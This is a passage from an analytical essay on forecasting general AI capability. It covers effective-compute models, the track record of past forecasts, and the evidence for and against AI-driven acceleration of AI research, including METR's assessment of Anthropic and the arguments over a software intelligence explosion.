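Other forecasters estimate how much effective compute general capability requires and when developers will have it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a typical example. It uses investment and hardware prices to estimate how many operations a developer can afford each year, then uses algorithmic progress to convert these into effective compute. It compares the result with the requirement to give a probability, for each year, that developers have enough.

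Ajeya Cotra made the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020, also for Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning that it changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to estimate the computation this would require. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, to 10⁵² FLOP, all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain.

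To project algorithmic progress, Cotra started from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Researchers could work directly on that benchmark and see quickly whether an idea helped. Nobody had a comparable test for transformative AI, so Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. Davidson reduced the rate similarly in a later model of AI takeoff speed. Over 20 years, halving every 16 months produces a 33,000-fold efficiency gain, compared with 256-fold for halving every two and a half years.

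How far such a discount moves the date depends on how fast compute is growing. Let D be the distance to the requirement in orders of magnitude, and let c and s be the yearly growth of training compute and of measured software efficiency, in the same units. If only a share d of the measured software progress applies to general capability, the time needed is

t = D / (c + d × s)

Suppose D is 6 and software efficiency on benchmarks improves 6x a year, so s is 0.78. With a discount of one half, general efficiency improves by √6, or about 2.4x, a year.

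| Share of software progress that applies generally | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Half | 5.5 years | 10.6 years |
| A quarter | 6.7 years | 16.2 years |

When compute grows 5x a year, as it has recently, even a severe discount on algorithmic progress adds less than three years to the forecast. If compute growth slows, the discount adds about ten years, because most of the remaining progress then has to come from software. So forecasters who expect spending on compute to level off have the most reason to care about breadth.

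A single average discount can still give too early a date, since general capability isn't reached until the slowest necessary field is. In an earlier invented example, a year's advances improved efficiency 16x in mathematics and 1.7x in translation, and the average formula gave 5.3x. Suppose those gains repeat every year, compute grows 5x a year, and both fields start six orders of magnitude short of the effective compute they need. Mathematics then reaches its target in 3.2 years and translation in 6.5. The average rate gives 4.2 years, which is more than two years too early for translation.

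Some models replace the single requirement with a range. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, relates effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson's takeoff model does something similar, and a key input is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first 20%. At the undiscounted rates in the table, a gap of four orders of magnitude would close in 2.7 years and a gap of eight in 5.4 years. Both models allow AI to master different tasks at different times, but each still uses one measure of effective compute for all tasks, so any software advance brings every task closer by the same factor.

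Cotra's original median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to 2040, partly because of a lower bar for what counts as transformative and partly because larger versions of existing methods seemed more likely to be enough. Davidson's takeoff model also gave 2040 at first. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and Davidson's model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings.

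Discounting for breadth may still have been right despite that history. The 16-month figure already implied slower progress than later measurements, such as the 6x a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so the discount made an existing underestimate worse. A forecaster today could accept Cotra's argument about benchmarks and still get a much earlier date from the newer rates.

### How the 2026 forecasts treat breadth

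The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, no longer bases the compute requirement on the brain. Its model extrapolates measures of AI's ability to write software until AI could replace a company's programmers, a milestone it calls an automated coder. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. The model forecasts progress in this one field in detail and converts the result into breadth at the end. The general-capability milestones "are calculated very roughly", according to the December 2025 description.

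In August 2026 the project added two ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling every five months and a threshold of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling every three and a half months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would arrive in late 2027.

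The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is arguably a broader measure than coding, since customers pay for many kinds of work, but the project uses it only to estimate when the coding milestone will be reached.

The August model handles breadth mainly through two simplifications. It treats the capability index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so one number represents all abilities. The project concedes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If Millidge is right that most recent progress comes from data aimed at particular skills, fields without such data will fall behind,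 and the model would not show it. Lifland adjusts for this by hand, guessing that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit.

The newest forecast gives much shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI's own contribution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large contribution by November. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

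There is less evidence for the second forecast than for the first. Nearly all of the post's extrapolations use measures of coding or AI research, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Extending that progress to law, medicine or management within months requires either that the abilities transfer or that automated researchers quickly produce whatever those fields still need. METR's 2025 comparison of fields suggests that a lagging field could take about two to ten years to catch up with software.

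The project's forecasts have also moved a lot in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, more because of modelling changes than new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for that milestone was mid-2032 in December 2025, and 11 months later Lifland expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Swings this large suggest that anyone using a single version should allow for several years of error.

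### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions, including some of Todd's own, with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

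| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
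| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd gives two reasons why the early forecasts missed so badly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged low scores. On a benchmark where scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to a rapid rise.

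The misses are less independent than they look, because reasoning training helped with mathematics and programming at the same time. A forecaster who failed to anticipate that one advance would have got several rows wrong. The table is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated reasoning training, but weaker evidence that they underestimate AI in general.

Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but it was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a security test. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated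 that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75% of the pace, something the scenario placed 24 months away would take 32 months.

The definition of general capability can shift a forecast by more than any of these errors. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same level of ability. Part of the 69-year difference comes from how people react to wording, but some respondents may also have thought an occupation includes work that a list of tasks leaves out.

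Forecasters' record on breadth is hard to judge from this evidence, because most of their checkable predictions concern mathematics, programming and revenue. Their predicted dates for mathematics were decades too late, but they were roughly right about GDP and employment. Making every forecast earlier by the size of the error in mathematics would mean generalising from the field where AI has improved fastest.

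## Whether progress in AI research alone could bring broad progress

An AI system that excelled at AI research might be mediocre at medicine or management and still lead quickly to systems that are good at both, because it could find the missing broad advances itself. A forecaster would then need to estimate only when AI can take over AI research, not how many steps remain in every field. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this possibility in detail. The argument has four links:

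- AI systems become very good at well-specified research tasks, such as making a piece of training code run faster.
- That skill speeds up research as a whole, including choosing questions and running experiments.
- Faster research produces faster algorithmic progress, even as the easy improvements run out.
- The resulting gains reach fields other than software and AI research.

Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress might then keep accelerating through better software, without any new chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion and think it could produce dramatically more capable systems within months.

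### Returns to research effort

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years and the next 1,000 make its software four times as efficient, r is 2.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of efficiency also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because total effort has to grow by that factor each time. The time for each doubling, relative to the previous one, is therefore

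2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go as follows:

| r | Each doubling relative to the last | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |

All three rows end with a 32-fold efficiency gain. With hardware fixed, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so some limit it leaves out must eventually stop them.

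Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved in several areas of computer science with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If both grow steadily, r is the number of software doublings a year divided by the number of researcher doublings. They conclude that software has probably doubled more often, so r is probably above 1.

Because efficiency gains are uncertain, r is uncertain too. If research effort doubles every year, Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year for software gives an r between 1 and 5.6. Parker Whitfill's objection to the older estimates could imply a rate of only 1.1x a year, which would give an r of 0.14.

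### What r leaves out

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and its supply grew throughout the period these estimates cover. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research effort can be modelled as the square root of labour times compute. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort only 1.41-fold, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. At an r of 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last instead of 21% less time.

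Better software can also make each AI researcher more skilled, which lowers the threshold. If doubling efficiency quadrupled the useful labour, research effort would double even with compute fixed, and the threshold would return to 1.

Extra researchers can't always work in parallel either, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Training a new model can take months, but in the bottom row of the table the fourth doubling takes only about two months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep shortening them. But a company that uses a twofold efficiency gain to halve the length of a training run gets an equally good model sooner, not a better one. Past estimates of r may also include gains that older methods got from larger training runs, and fixed hardware would not provide those gains.

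The formula doesn't account for breadth, because it has only one number for software. If only half of the 32-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, applied to law or nursing, the gain there would be less than sixfold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

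METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

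When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The lower figure could also mean that other companies sped up less.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which is consistent with AI causing 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9x speed-up, or about 0.7. If the true speed-up were 1.4x, the same share would give only about 1.3x.

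Readers have to take most of this on trust, including METR's report that it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Public models alone are also weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that their results could show one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged trend, but the scores of internal models rule that out.

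### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and software efficiency 6x, so effective compute grows 30x. Capability indices rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling their pace requires effective compute to grow 30², or 900x, a year. If training compute still grows 5x, software efficiency has to grow 180x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.9 times the old rate of software progress, close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times. If Anthropic's training compute was growing more slowly than 5x a year, the multiple would be nearer 2.

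Cotra then assumes, as in the square-root example, that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Because ideas get harder to find at the faster pace, the multiple needed by now may be about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the required speed-up depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For a 2.9-fold rise in software progress, the required speed-up is about 35x if labour has a weight of 30%, 8.4x at 50% and 4.6x at 70%. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

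Output data give some support for a smaller number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing 8 times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that 8 times as much code implies researchers are more than twice as productive. That holds only if each line is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

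Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A moderate rise in model capability brought a large rise in research labour, and research sped up about twofold without faster growth in compute. If experimental compute were already a tight limit, the extra labour would have made little difference. But compute could still become a tight limit later, when labour has grown further, and Davidson thinks that was always the more plausible version of the objection.

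### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI were speeding up research in general, publicly reported discoveries should be arriving faster. In an August 2026 note, METR checked whether the pace of three kinds of discovery had changed. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that it still contains some mistakes.

| Kind of discovery | Acceleration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Sharp | OpenSSL, an encryption library: 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 |
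| Mathematical results | Likely, but hard to measure | Faster solution of problems posed by Paul Erdős |
| Optimizations | None clear | Stockfish, a chess program: still gaining about 50 rating points a year |

Even the sharp rise in vulnerabilities overstates the gain in useful discoveries, since the number that attackers exploit grew much less.

The optimization data are the closest public match to algorithmic progress in AI. One of the seven series tracks a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, where trying an idea takes few resources. AI systems had made five credited contributions there, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. Records had fallen regularly since September 2025, perhaps with uncredited help from AI, but METR could not tell whether this was an acceleration. METR called the general lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle".

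Secrecy is one possible explanation, because AI companies have good reason to hide the methods that make training cheaper. Anthropic also limits how much its public models will help with frontier model development. The November assessment fits this explanation, since the acceleration METR found was inside a company. People may also have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, or optimization may be harder for language models.

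One of the seven series tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a later AI-generated proof, from November, that the exact value is 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. This theoretical advance doesn't by itself make AI training cheaper, because the exponent describes what happens as matrices become extremely large.

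### Research that needs judgement

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon tests in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

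Designing a useful evaluation is part of AI research, so this result bears on whether skill at well-specified tasks speeds up research as a whole. Choosing a research direction is similar, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and the answer is hard to turn into a training reward. Consistent with this, the assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life".

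If half the work in a research project is well specified and the other half is judgement, and AI makes the first half almost instant while researchers keep making the decisions, the project takes about half as long. This would double research speed, but the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers would require AI to save time on at least nine-tenths of the work.

### Google DeepMind's conflicting evidence

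In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

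In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes him as Google DeepMind's chief.

The two statements could both be true. AI could contribute a great deal and still leave the pace unchanged if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the October report remains a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's speed-up applies to the whole industry. It disputes the inference that research overall gets faster because AI writes code.

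### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason is progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school contest problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand concepts as well as prove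 conjectures, while AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works better and don't much care whether anyone understands why.

Patel gives the Transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified attention as a way to pass information across long sequences. A system that persistently combined known ideas might have found it. If many more such combinations remain undiscovered, even a system with research judgement well below that of the best people could produce broad advances.

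Patel therefore disputes the idea that weak judgement will hold research back. Automation data from Anthropic offer some support, since Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Patel also cites OpenAI, where the researchers who used AI coding agents most were each using more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. That figure reflects how much they valued the agents, or how cheap the company made them, and doesn't measure how much they discovered.

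The comparison is weakest on how easily answers can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but the value of a new training method may show up only in a large, expensive run. For example, multi-query attention gave no training gain in tests on a small model, so a system that searched through thousands of ideas at that size would probably have rejected it. Results in the public training contest take little computation to check, so Patel's argument should apply easily there, but AI had contributed only modestly by August.

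### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but not that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop corresponds to r, then r is between about 0.1 and 0.2, far below Eth and Davidson's estimate. His reasons include diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that companies have needed to keep up the pace of progress. He thinks better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

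This mainly disputes that faster research leads to faster algorithmic progress. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate is evidence against his view of the current pace, but much weaker evidence about r. Even with r below 1, the speed of progress could double once when AI began contributing to the research, then gradually fall again. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

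In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) also doubts that benchmark skill carries over to real research. The paper compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI with an extrapolated horizon of 100 hours would therefore manage tasks of about three hours at OpenAI.

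A constant 33-fold gap would only delay automation, by about 20 months (five doublings at four months each). But Naam finds the gap grew between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. However, four months is a short period to judge a trend by, and tasks inside a company may get harder as staff hand over more ambitious work.

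### Whether the gains would reach other fields

This evidence provides little information about progress in medicine, law or management. METR found a speed-up in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and it considers their connection to broader real-world ability uncertain. Epoch AI found a similar limit in its own study of acceleration, where the only measure that had not sped up was WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark on which models had no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that set-up, though there was too little older data to be sure that the rate of progress had not changed.

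Automated researchers could bring broad progress by discovering a general learning method, such as one that lets a model keep learning on the job. Whether they find one depends partly on what their developers ask them to improve. If the goal is to raise a capability index weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, they will favour methods that raise those scores, and a method that helps mainly with slow, hard-to-score work could look worthless. Developers could reduce this bias by testing new methods on fields they left out of training.

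Otherwise, AI researchers could build the training data and practice environments for one field after another. They would do the technical work quickly, but some fields also need feedback that faster research can't speed up, such as whether a patient recovered or a contract held up. If a field needs three months of research and six months of such feedback, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 9 months to 6.3, so the field moves only 1.4 times as fast. Many fields could go through this at once, so the total delay would be much shorter than the sum of the delays in each field. The delay would be longest in fields where feedback takes years.
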